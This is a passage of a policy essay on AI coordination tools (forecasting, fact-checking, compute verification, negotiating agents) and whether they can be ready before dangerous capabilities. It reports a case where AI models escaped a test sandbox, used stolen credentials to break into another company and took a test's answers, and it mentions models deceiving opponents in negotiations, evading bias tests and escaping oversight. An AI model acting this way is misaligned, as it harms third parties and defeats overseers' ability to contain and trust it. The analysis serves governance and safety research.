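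Forethought sees validation as the main problem, since nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Developers can test the method on historical events, using models trained only on text from before those events, but a plausible scenario can still be wrong. The tool may be more useful for finding out why two governments disagree. If a treaty holds in scenarios that use one government's assumptions but collapses in scenarios that use the other's, their analysts can change one assumption at a time until they find the one responsible.

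### Analyzing open sources

Forecasts and scenarios both depend on knowing what is happening now. Forethought's third design automates open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as financial disclosures, official statements and records of past behavior. A user clicks on a news story and gets a short report on who gains from it, what it suggests about hidden facts, and which explanations fit the evidence. One version would show how strongly each piece of evidence supports each explanation and let users enter their own starting beliefs.

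This could help the two states that both expected to win. A gave itself a 70 percent chance, while B gave A only 40 percent. Suppose the tool finds public evidence of delays in B's chip factories, and both sides accept that such delays are four times more likely if A is going to win than if B is. A's estimate of its own chances rises to 90 percent, and B's estimate of A's chances rises to 73 percent. The gap narrows from 30 points to about 18, and a deal that gives A between roughly 80 and 83 becomes possible. If the delays were only twice as likely, the gap would still be 25 points and no deal would be possible.

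But both have to accept the "four times", and B has an obvious reason to argue that the delays mean nothing. States would also adapt to the tool by choosing more carefully what they reveal. Forethought expects that the most important situations will often be those with the most hidden information. It still tentatively thinks the tool would do more good than harm, because analysts could get much more out of public information than they do now. An AI auditor with access to private records could fill some of the gaps if the governments allowed it.

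### Tracing claims to their sources

An analyst can easily mistake repetition for confirmation. Twelve articles reporting that B has a secret data center may all depend on the same anonymous post. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a provenance tool that would split documents into individual claims, trace the citations back to the original evidence, and rate the reliability of every link. It would also detect circular citations. A related tool would score public figures and organizations on whether their factual claims were accurate, their predictions came true, and they kept their promises.

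Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but errors add up along a chain of citations. A tool that judges each link correctly 95 percent of the time has a 77 percent chance of getting five in a row right. Vague claims are also hard to score, and someone has to decide what counts as true on controversial subjects. Forethought suggests letting users choose the sources they trust. That would make the tool more popular, but A and B could then each get a report that confirmed what they already believed.

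Information would be easier to trace if its origin were better recorded when it was created. Goldhaber's *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* recommends attaching details of origin and authorship to documents and data, with cryptographic guarantees where the stakes are high.

### AI-written Community Notes

The best evidence that people with opposing views can accept an AI's account of the facts comes from Community Notes on X. AI systems have been able to write these notes since September 2025, and their notes need the same approval from across the political spectrum as notes by volunteers.

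R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers 423,915 notes from the first seven months. X displayed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human ones. Most notes never got enough ratings for a decision. Among those that did, 89 percent of the AI notes succeeded, compared with 69 percent of the human notes. But the AI systems may have chosen easier posts. They can write only about posts they classify as misleading, and they rarely cover the cryptocurrency spam that takes up much of the volunteers' time.

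Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison. They compared 1,614 notes that their own AI system wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human notes. But X lets AI systems write about a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes tend to appear later and collect fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

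Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes on average. In one of the study's statistical models, the AI notes' advantage on a 100-point scale was about 10 points among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. It was also smaller among raters with more extreme views. Such notes may therefore appeal less to rival governments, whose positions are probably more like those of committed partisans than of neutral raters.

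The advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. AI notes also depend on human reporting. The sources they cite most include Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes, so a government that considers Western media biased may reject a note because of its sources alone.

Both studies measure whether people found the notes helpful, not whether they were true. A false but well-written note could get good ratings from both sides.

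### Would a rival believe it?

Forethought calls trust the central challenge for such tools and hopes that people will base it on a public track record. This should work well for ordinary forecasts, because anyone can check whether the events happened. It works less well for an AI race, because very few questions about secret programs or the effects of a treaty have a clear answer within a year. In spring 2026, even 99 questions weren't enough for Metaculus to tell whether its Pros or the AI systems were better. One side could also build a model to produce honest forecasts for years and then exaggerate that side's lead in a crucial negotiation.

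B could look for simple forms of bias by swapping the countries' names in questions and seeing whether the answers change. Forethought proposes "flip tests" of this kind as part of a public benchmark for honesty, along with tests for flattery, manipulation and overconfidence. Flip tests would catch a model that generally favors its developer's country, but probably not one whose developer had trained it to recognize the test.

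Using several models makes it harder for one government to control the result. If A's model and B's model give similar answers, neither side can easily blame the other's engineers. But agreement is weaker evidence if both models learned from much the same text. Suppose four models are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points. Averaging their answers reduces the typical error to 5 points if their errors are independent, but only to about 9 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the second case, adding more models like them hardly helps.

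Developers already look for models that make different mistakes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, strongly recommends mixing model families and describes an experimental system from the forecasting company Mantic that combines models from Google, OpenAI and xAI with a specially trained open-weight model. But in the summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored 12 points below the Pros, while a team of the top ten almost tied with them. If B's model is much worse than A's, giving it equal weight may be good diplomacy but will probably make the forecast less accurate.

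Open weights offer a different kind of reassurance. If anyone can download a model, B can run it on its own computers, confirm that A is using the same version, and ask questions without revealing them to A. Open models may also be good enough for this job. Mantic's specially trained one matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was a leading model in late 2025. B still can't read the weights to find a hidden bias, so it might want to train the model further itself. The two sides would also have to agree on the documents the model reads, since even an honest forecaster will go wrong if one of them can plant false news in its search results. (A forecast can also be worth more to people who keep it to themselves, like the founder who told Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market.)

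Community Notes avoids some of this distrust because readers don't have to trust the author. R Street found that X doesn't disclose who runs the AI accounts or which models they use, and Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reported that X's own model, Grok, would draft some notes. Raters protect readers because they can reject any draft. A and B could similarly let any model draft a statement of facts and publish it only if analysts from both governments approve. The published statement would probably be short, since even on X only 16 percent of AI notes about politics reached the public.

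The same abilities are useful for persuasion. In Forethought's plan for extending Community Notes across the internet, AI classifiers would predict which notes a broad range of readers would find helpful, so that good ones could appear sooner. A propagandist could use such a classifier to test thousands of false statements and pick the one that both sides are most likely to believe. Forethought also proposes software that highlights misleading rhetoric and misused citations. This would help readers who used it, but Forethought roughly estimates that it would cost at least $1, and possibly hundreds of dollars, per hour of reading. A foreign ministry can afford that for a treaty draft, but most of the public would have to rely on other people's checks.

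Governments that leave forecasting to a machine may also lose the benefit of working through the forecast themselves, which Harford says can be as valuable as the final number. He cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarization. Analysts from A and B could make forecasts together, with AI systems as additional competitors. This arrangement would probably work best with people who don't speak for their governments, since a diplomat who admits that the other side is ahead weakens her own position in the talks.

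## Whether the tools can be ready in time

Some of the dangers that coordination tools are supposed to help with arrived in 2026, while most of the tools were still prototypes. The tools could still be ready before the dangerous capabilities that don't exist yet, most importantly AI systems that can do AI research without people.

### Which dangerous capabilities have arrived

Hacking ability came first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on April 7 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost twenty years. If a capability like this arrives seven months earlier than expected, that more than cancels a tool's six-month head start.

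In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into the AI company Hugging Face with stolen credentials and further exploits, and took the answers to the hacking test that OpenAI was running. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the more capable model. This was a serious failure of containment, but people could still switch the model off. No AI system is known to have permanently escaped human control.

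It is harder to tell when AI models become able to help with biological weapons, because nobody can safely test that ability in full. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 added stronger safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would give a novice substantial help.

AI research is only partly automated. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors with little human oversight. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies wrote that these companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which implies that they had not yet done so.

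The missing part may not take long. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in July that many experts consider an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving AI faster and faster) plausible within two years, which would be by the middle of 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This is a planning date rather than a forecast, but a tool that can't be in use by then may be too late.

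### How far the tools have got

A prototype shows that a tool does its job when nobody is trying very hard to break it. A treaty needs a tool that also works when a state is trying to break it, and that both governments are willing to use. The tools described so far are at very different points:

| Tool | Working prototype | Reliable against a determined state | In use between rival governments |
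|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps and recomputation | In part, on a few machines | No | No |
| Memory wipes | Yes, on a hobby computer | Untested | No |
| AI auditor | Narrow demonstrations only | No | No |
| AI delegates | Yes, and companies use them with suppliers | No | No known trial |
| AI facilitators | Yes, with groups of citizens | Untested | No known trial |
| Forecasting systems | Yes, about level with the best people on general questions | Weak on treaties and on AI itself | No known joint use |
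| Fact-checks that both sides rate | Yes, in daily use on X | Untested | No known use |

Demonstrating reliability takes many tests. If a ministry wants 95 percent confidence that its delegate reveals the government's bottom line in fewer than one negotiation in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 test negotiations in a row without a leak. Simulated talks can easily reach such numbers, as the 2025 tournament did with its 180,000 negotiations. But the value of the test depends on how skilled its attackers are, and a foreign intelligence service won't share its best methods with the ministry.

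The security standard the tools must meet is also rising. A tap or a delegate's server that could withstand skilled human hackers in 2025 may not withstand a model like Mythos, so designs tested before April 2026 probably need retesting. Dangerous capabilities therefore set a deadline for the tools, and each one that arrives early also adds to the remaining work.

The effort to detect nuclear tests gives some idea of how long the last two stages can take. The United States began its Vela program to detect nuclear explosions in 1959. It launched the first Vela satellites in October 1963, a week after a treaty banning tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water took effect. The engineering took about four years with a superpower's funding.

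Acceptance was less predictable. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, then spent years disagreeing about how to measure them. Once both leaders wanted a Joint Verification Experiment, it took nine months. They agreed to it in December 1987, and by the following September each country had measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty took effect in December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed.

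If a serious program for AI verification began in January 2027 and took as long as the first Vela satellites did, it would finish in early 2031, well after the middle of 2028. That timeline of about four years is close to the Oxford estimate of five years of serious effort. A cruder system could still be ready in time. Inspectors who count chips and install cameras need very little new technology, so most of the lead time would go to getting two governments to agree.

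### Do good tools need dangerous models?

The tools may be unable to come before the dangerous capabilities, even in principle, because both may require the same abilities. An AI delegate that can negotiate competently with a foreign government has to plan over months, work out what others want, keep secrets and notice tricks. A model that does all this well enough to negotiate a treaty could probably also deceive its developers or run a long hacking campaign.

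Suppose that is right, and the delegate and the dangerous capability become possible on the same day. If ministries then need 30 months to test and approve the delegate, it will be 30 months late. Funders can shorten that delay, such as by having officials practice with weaker models beforehand, but no amount of money will make the tool ready before the danger. If the delegate can instead run on a model from a year before the danger, the same delay will make it 18 months late, and it will be on time if ministries can finish within the year. Whether the tool can be ready in time therefore depends heavily on how much less ability it needs than the dangerous capability does, measured in months of AI progress.

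The argument assumes that AI abilities improve together, but so far they have improved unevenly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its benchmark. By then, OpenAI's models could already break into another company. AI research was not yet fully automated, so neither useful forecasting nor dangerous hacking depended on it. A defender of the argument can reply that the hardest part of building any of these tools is making it reliable against a hostile state, which might not be possible until models are good at nearly everything.

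The reply is most convincing for AI auditors. An auditor has to spot forgeries that the other side makes with the best AI available, so no fixed level of ability is safely enough. Suppose today's auditor catches 90 percent of forgeries by last year's models and half of those by this year's. A better auditor next year may catch 90 percent of this year's forgeries, but by then the forger will have a better model too. Requiring states to commit to their records before they know which ones will be checked probably helps more than improving the auditor.

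Whether a negotiation tool can be ready in time depends on how much it does alone. An ordinary computer can search for good packages of terms, and models already have the conversational skill to interview officials about their priorities. The tool needs dangerous capabilities when it bargains unsupervised against an opponent who wants to exploit it. A government can leave that bargaining to diplomats, which would be slower but could make the rest of the tool available years earlier.

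Forecasting tools can mostly be ready before dangerous AI capabilities arrive. Their worst remaining weaknesses come partly from a lack of evidence, which would also limit a more capable model. Public sources reveal little about secret programs, and there are no past AI treaties to learn from.

The argument hardly applies to compute verification, where the speed of progress depends on engineering, installation and permission to enter data centers. Dangerous models might even save months of red-teaming if a company let engineers attack their own designs with a model too good at hacking to release.

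How soon some of the rest can be ready depends on the law. A compulsory register of chips needs an authority with the legal power to enforce it. Even AI companies in the same country can't simply agree to slow down together. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who wants the option of a slowdown, warned in July that coordinating one would raise antitrust issues, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Somebody would have to get an exemption or a new law, and better software would do little to speed that up.

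### A pause in reserve

In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, Buterin writes that the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay was that there may be too little time for d/acc. The critics said his program would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away. But they thought human-level AI was more likely to be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that, which would mean 2028 and 2031 counting from January 2025. On that schedule, they argued, speeding up good technologies wouldn't be enough, and governments would also have to slow down the dangerous ones.

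Buterin would start with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop an AI that causes harm. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do something catastrophic, which would give them a reason to secure it. If he were convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment.

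One way to prepare is to make owners register industrial AI hardware and verify its location. Buterin's more advanced idea is to put a trusted chip in every such machine, which would let it run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would be the same for all machines, so nobody could keep one data center running without keeping all of them running, which makes it hard to exempt an army. The scheme wouldn't affect ordinary laptops, and it would affect developers very little until someone used it to impose a pause.

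A pause delays the danger itself, so it can help more than a small speedup of a tool. In the earlier illustration, speeding up the tool by six months raised its chance of coming first from 25 to 37 percent. Delaying the danger by one to two years would raise it to between 50 and 75 percent. This assumes that work on the tool continues during the pause, which is easier for taps and treaty law than for AI delegates that need the data centers the pause would restrict. Buterin thinks the time would be unusually productive, and says a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency.

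But the lock would also take time to become effective. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, every new chip has the lock, and the old chips keep running. Locked chips would then make up 90 percent of the total after 3.3 years and 99 percent after 6.6 years. If computing power triples every year, they would reach those shares after 2.1 and 4.2 years. So even if every chipmaker had started in January 2025, the smaller cut might not have been possible until 2027 or 2028. Governments could order the owners of old chips to switch them off, but that would bring back the risk that governments exempt their own militaries.

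Chinese manufacturers would also have to take part, because a lock in American chips alone would miss a growing part of China's computing power. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own supply.

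A missed signature could also stop the world's AI by accident. Three bodies that each sign weekly must produce 156 signatures a year. If each signature has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to arrive, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is about 14 percent. A grace period of a few weeks would mostly solve this, but it would delay a real pause by the same amount.

The biggest difficulty is that Buterin's pause itself requires coordination, so it faces much the same obstacles as the other coordination tools. Rivals would have to agree to install the lock, and each would need to check that the other's machines had it. Buterin proposes random inspections for this. He presents both liability and the lock as stopgaps, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now. He also wants limits that apply equally to everyone, and rejects the idea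 that the United States should first win a decisive lead and then force China to accept a cap.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

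The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them don't want a pause but do want the option of one, with a third party to support it.

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that the statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the smaller lab Thinking Machines. In a copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 533 signatures are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. By August 4, the statement had more than 1,300 signatures.

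Many of the signatories are senior, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Zvi passes on a rough count, based on LinkedIn figures, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. He also noticed that SpaceX's AI division was missing.

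Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI said that AI might at some point advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. The statement was therefore less of a staff revolt than it might look. Unfortunately, neither company mentioned money in its endorsement, though a sum that is small for either could double the world's spending on verification for international agreements.

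The statement's "technical tools" for pacing rivals would presumably be tools for verification, though it never uses that word. In the comment he published with his signature, Wolfe asks for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Experts told Nolan that companies want a neutral party that can confirm a slowdown is happening and apply the same rules to everyone at once.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement played down the danger. He particularly objected to buying time for security measures and oversight, because he doubts that either would restrain AI systems once they are rapidly improving themselves. If he is right, the tools must be ready sooner. Monitoring data centers would help only if rivals used it to stop before this self-improvement was well under way.

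### What governments did next

No government seems to have responded by funding verification. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed the statement a week after it came out and called for mandatory rules. The agency best placed to test such tools was CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. Another Democrat, Ro Khanna (2026), complained in an August letter that it had no permanent director while Chinese models were advancing quickly. He quoted a researcher who said that one of them, Kimi K3, lacked the guardrails to stop it from escaping a test environment.

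Pressure continued in September. In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish the government's confidential, voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. This secrecy is a difficulty for international tools too, because a foreign government can't judge or copy a review process it isn't allowed to read.

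The United States and China took the most concrete step. On September 20, Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out chip export controls. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, the two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

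The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model broke into a Chinese company, Beijing might take it for an attack. But Washington could report the break-in only after learning of it. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing could have known about the break-in well before Washington had anything to report.

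Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the alert, since a state that had launched a deliberate attack might well call it an accident. A verification tool could help. If the laboratory's network taps had recorded hashes of the model's traffic, the laboratory could later show that the traffic came from a test without handing over everything else on its machines. Neither government has proposed such a tool. As late as November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

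A week earlier, Bessent had said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in charge. The dialogue came with no commitment to slow AI development. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said cooperation might begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder progress.

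Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could stifle the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The next day Bessent announced one result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself.

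Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans in charge of military AI is sensible but very hard to check. From outside, a strike that an officer considered for an hour looks the same as one that an officer approved with a single click. The Oxford researchers expected verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort, so the two leaders have started with the kind of agreement whose verification tools are furthest from ready. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

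None of these announcements funds or adopts verification. Rivalry also continued that week, as the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

Exchanging test methods is the part of the dialogue that could most easily lead to verification. Both governments could test the same openly available model and compare results. This would reveal no secrets and would give their engineers practice in checking each other's work. Trump and Xi will have another opportunity in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, although tariffs will probably take up much of their time.

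## When one side has the better negotiating agent

Even if negotiation tools are ready in time, some governments and companies will have better ones than others. This is an access gap, a difference between parties in when they get a tool or how good their version is. The side with the better AI delegate could get more out of every deal. But the other side may expect this and refuse to negotiate through AI at all, and then both may lose an agreement they needed.

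### An office market with unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their AI agents should behave. The agents, each with a $100 budget, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

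Anthropic also ran a secret test, using four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one all-Opus market counted for the real exchange, so nobody lost money by having a weaker agent.

Employees with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than employees with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are large in a market where the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Items offered by Opus agents were also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference could be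 due to chance.

The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result. With so few people, the survey would probably have missed even a real preference shared by two thirds of employees. When they answered, employees could see their results from all four markets, though not which model had represented them. A government would see the result of only one negotiation, so it would have even less evidence that its agent was weaker.

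The participants in this small experiment were volunteers from one company trading cheap things with colleagues, and Anthropic didn't try to make the market adversarial. Opus agents may also have been better at choosing which deals to pursue, which would exaggerate their effect on prices. The dollar amounts are therefore a poor guide to how much a better agent would matter in negotiating a treaty. The more useful finding is that people can do worse because of their agent and still think the deal was fair.

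In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices had agents trade books for them. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. However, the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent and its owner agreed 61 percent of the time on which of two books was better, compared with 50 percent by chance. A government with a weaker model might therefore reduce its disadvantage by briefing its agent thoroughly.

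### Other tests of strong against weak

The gaps were larger in a study of supply contracts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment in which only the buyer knew how strong demand was. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 65 percent of the joint gain when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 52 percent when the roles were reversed. As the seller, it got its larger share partly by holding out longer. All 480 of these mixed negotiations ended in a deal, and the joint gain was about as large as when both sides used the same model, so unequal access mainly changed how the gain was divided.

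General ability didn't always decide which model came out ahead. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. The weakest models made a more basic mistake, accepting contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations. Two older models that don't reason before answering accounted for nearly all of these contracts, and the flagships never accepted one when they negotiated with copies of themselves.

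*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern earlier, when agents bargained over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Weak sellers accepted prices up to 14 percent lower than in talks between two strong agents, and weak buyers paid up to about 2 percent more. The worst model also agreed to exceed its client's budget in nearly 12 percent of cases. Those models are now old, and a simple program that rejects any price above the budget would prevent the overspending.

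Bargaining theory predicts that if only one side knows both sides' limits, that side can take most of the gain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this with five models and found that the informed agents ended up with less than half. They regularly misled their opponents but still drifted toward the other side's ambitious offers. This is only mildly reassuring, because agents that the researchers trained to maximize profit got better deals and became less honest. A ministry that can afford to train its own delegate may get one that uses its advantages better than ordinary models do.

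### When the weaker side refuses

The agents in these experiments had to take part, so the high rates of agreement don't show whether a government would agree to use such tools.

Suppose a deal would create a joint gain of 10. The side with the stronger agent expects to get 8, leaving 2 for the weaker side. If the weaker side is sure of its 2 and would otherwise get nothing, it should sign. In this case, the access gap affects only how the gains are divided, though the split may be unfair.

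Now suppose the stronger side's agent drafted most of a 400-page treaty. The weaker side fears hidden terms that would reduce its payoff by 3, such as a definition that exempts some of the stronger side's data centers. It now expects 2 − 3 = −1, so it refuses to use the tools. The stronger side loses the 8 it would have gained, even if it never meant to hide anything.

This fear is reasonable. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organizations, the stronger agent is better placed to find and exploit a flaw in its opponent.

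Project Deal suggests that the fear of facing a better negotiating agent is hard to dispel, because a minister who finds a draft fair has learned little about whether it is. A government may sign a poor deal if it doesn't know that the other side has a better agent, and may reject a good deal if it does know.

The weaker side may also do better negotiating without AI. Suppose diplomats on their own could reach a simpler deal worth 6 and split it evenly. The weaker side would get 3, more than the 2 it would get with the AI tools, so it would turn the tools down even if it fully trusted the treaty. It has another reason to refuse if it expects the stronger side to use its 8 to extend its lead before the next negotiation.

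Since the stronger side also loses from a refusal, it has a reason to make the tools acceptable. The last column of this table assumes that it hides nothing:

| Arrangement | Weaker side's share | Hidden cost it fears | What it expects | Stronger side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 2 | 3 | −1, so it refuses | 0 |
| Stronger side offers more | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Reviewer removes two thirds of the feared cost | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
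| Equally good agents | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The stronger side would rather pay for a reviewer, and the weaker side would rather have an equally good agent, so they may have to bargain over the remedy before they negotiate the deal itself. If the stronger side makes a more generous offer instead, the weaker side can't be sure that hidden terms won't take the extra back. The offer is easier to trust if the extra is something the weaker side can check at once, such as money paid on signing.

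### Who would have the weaker agent

Leading AI developers can use unreleased models to negotiate, while a smaller developer may have to rent its agent from a competitor. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) points out that customers who use a model through its provider may depend on that provider for access and have little control over updates. A small company in talks about slowing AI research would be unwise to plan its strategy on a rival's servers.

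The leading companies are more evenly matched. In negotiations Liang and Xu ran between flagship models, swapping the buyer and seller models changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. A model's general ability poorly predicted whether it would win. That uncertainty could help, because companies that don't know whose agent is better have more reason to accept fair rules.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that governments might sell other states export versions of agents with weaker planning or less autonomy, much as they already restrict chip exports. A small state could download an open model instead, but it would still need computing power and engineers to use it well.

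Small states often send a few diplomats to face large, well-staffed ministries. A decent agent that reads every draft could narrow that gap, even if the other side's agent is better. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is more troubling than existing inequality. A small state should compare its prospects with what it could get if neither side used agents, and sometimes it will do better with agents, even if its own is the weaker one.

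Parties with more money can also buy more computation for the same model. On the general reasoning tasks in *GIM* (2026), raising several models' thinking effort from low to high improved their results by about as much as the difference between two leading models. But when Liang and Xu varied GPT-5.2's effort, the talks got faster and the agents divided the gains about the same way. Both agents used the same setting in each negotiation, so this doesn't show what happens when only one side pays for more thinking.

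A rich party could also run many agents at once to explore different strategies, although Sharp and colleagues note that the benefit can be much smaller if the agents are too alike. Most states should be able to afford this. If a simulated negotiation costs $10, a ministry can run 100,000 of them for $1 million, which isn't much for an important treaty. Computation is more likely to be a problem for small companies, or for states that can't get enough chips.

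### Remedies and their weaknesses

**A common mediator** could search for good packages for both sides, as in Forethought's design with delegates and a neutral mediator. The weaker side's delegate would then have less bargaining to do, but it would still have to tell the mediator what its government wants, and a poor delegate may do this badly. The stronger side may also reject a mediator that aims for an equal split if it expects 8 from direct talks. It should accept such a mediator only if it believes the weaker side would otherwise walk away.

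**Giving both sides the same model** would remove the most obvious source of unfairness, but the side with the better model would have to share it, and the other side would have to believe that it has no hidden loyalty. Using the same model also doesn't guarantee equal results. All the agents in *Advancing AI Negotiations* ran on the same small model, but some did far better than others because of their instructions. When two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiated in Liang and Xu's study, the buyer took 91 percent of the gain.

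In the same study, the division depended more on how patient each agent was told to be than on which model it used. Across pairings of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, including each model against itself, buyers got about 67 percent when they were the patient side and 26 percent when the seller was. A weaker party could exploit this simply by telling its agent not to hurry. However, each agent in the experiment knew how patient the other was supposed to be, whereas a real opponent might not believe that the other side is willing to wait.

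Some researchers would instead give everyone access to a basic agent, or use credentials to ensure that agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials might work in a consumer market, but a small state can't choose a less capable neighbor. An international body could provide the basic agent, though Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition.

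**Independent review** directly addresses the fear of hidden costs. In the example, the weaker side would sign if the reviewer removed more than a third of the cost it feared. Reviewers should be good at catching problems that a calculation can expose, such as a contract that loses money, but they will find it harder to spot a loophole that matters only in circumstances nobody has thought of.

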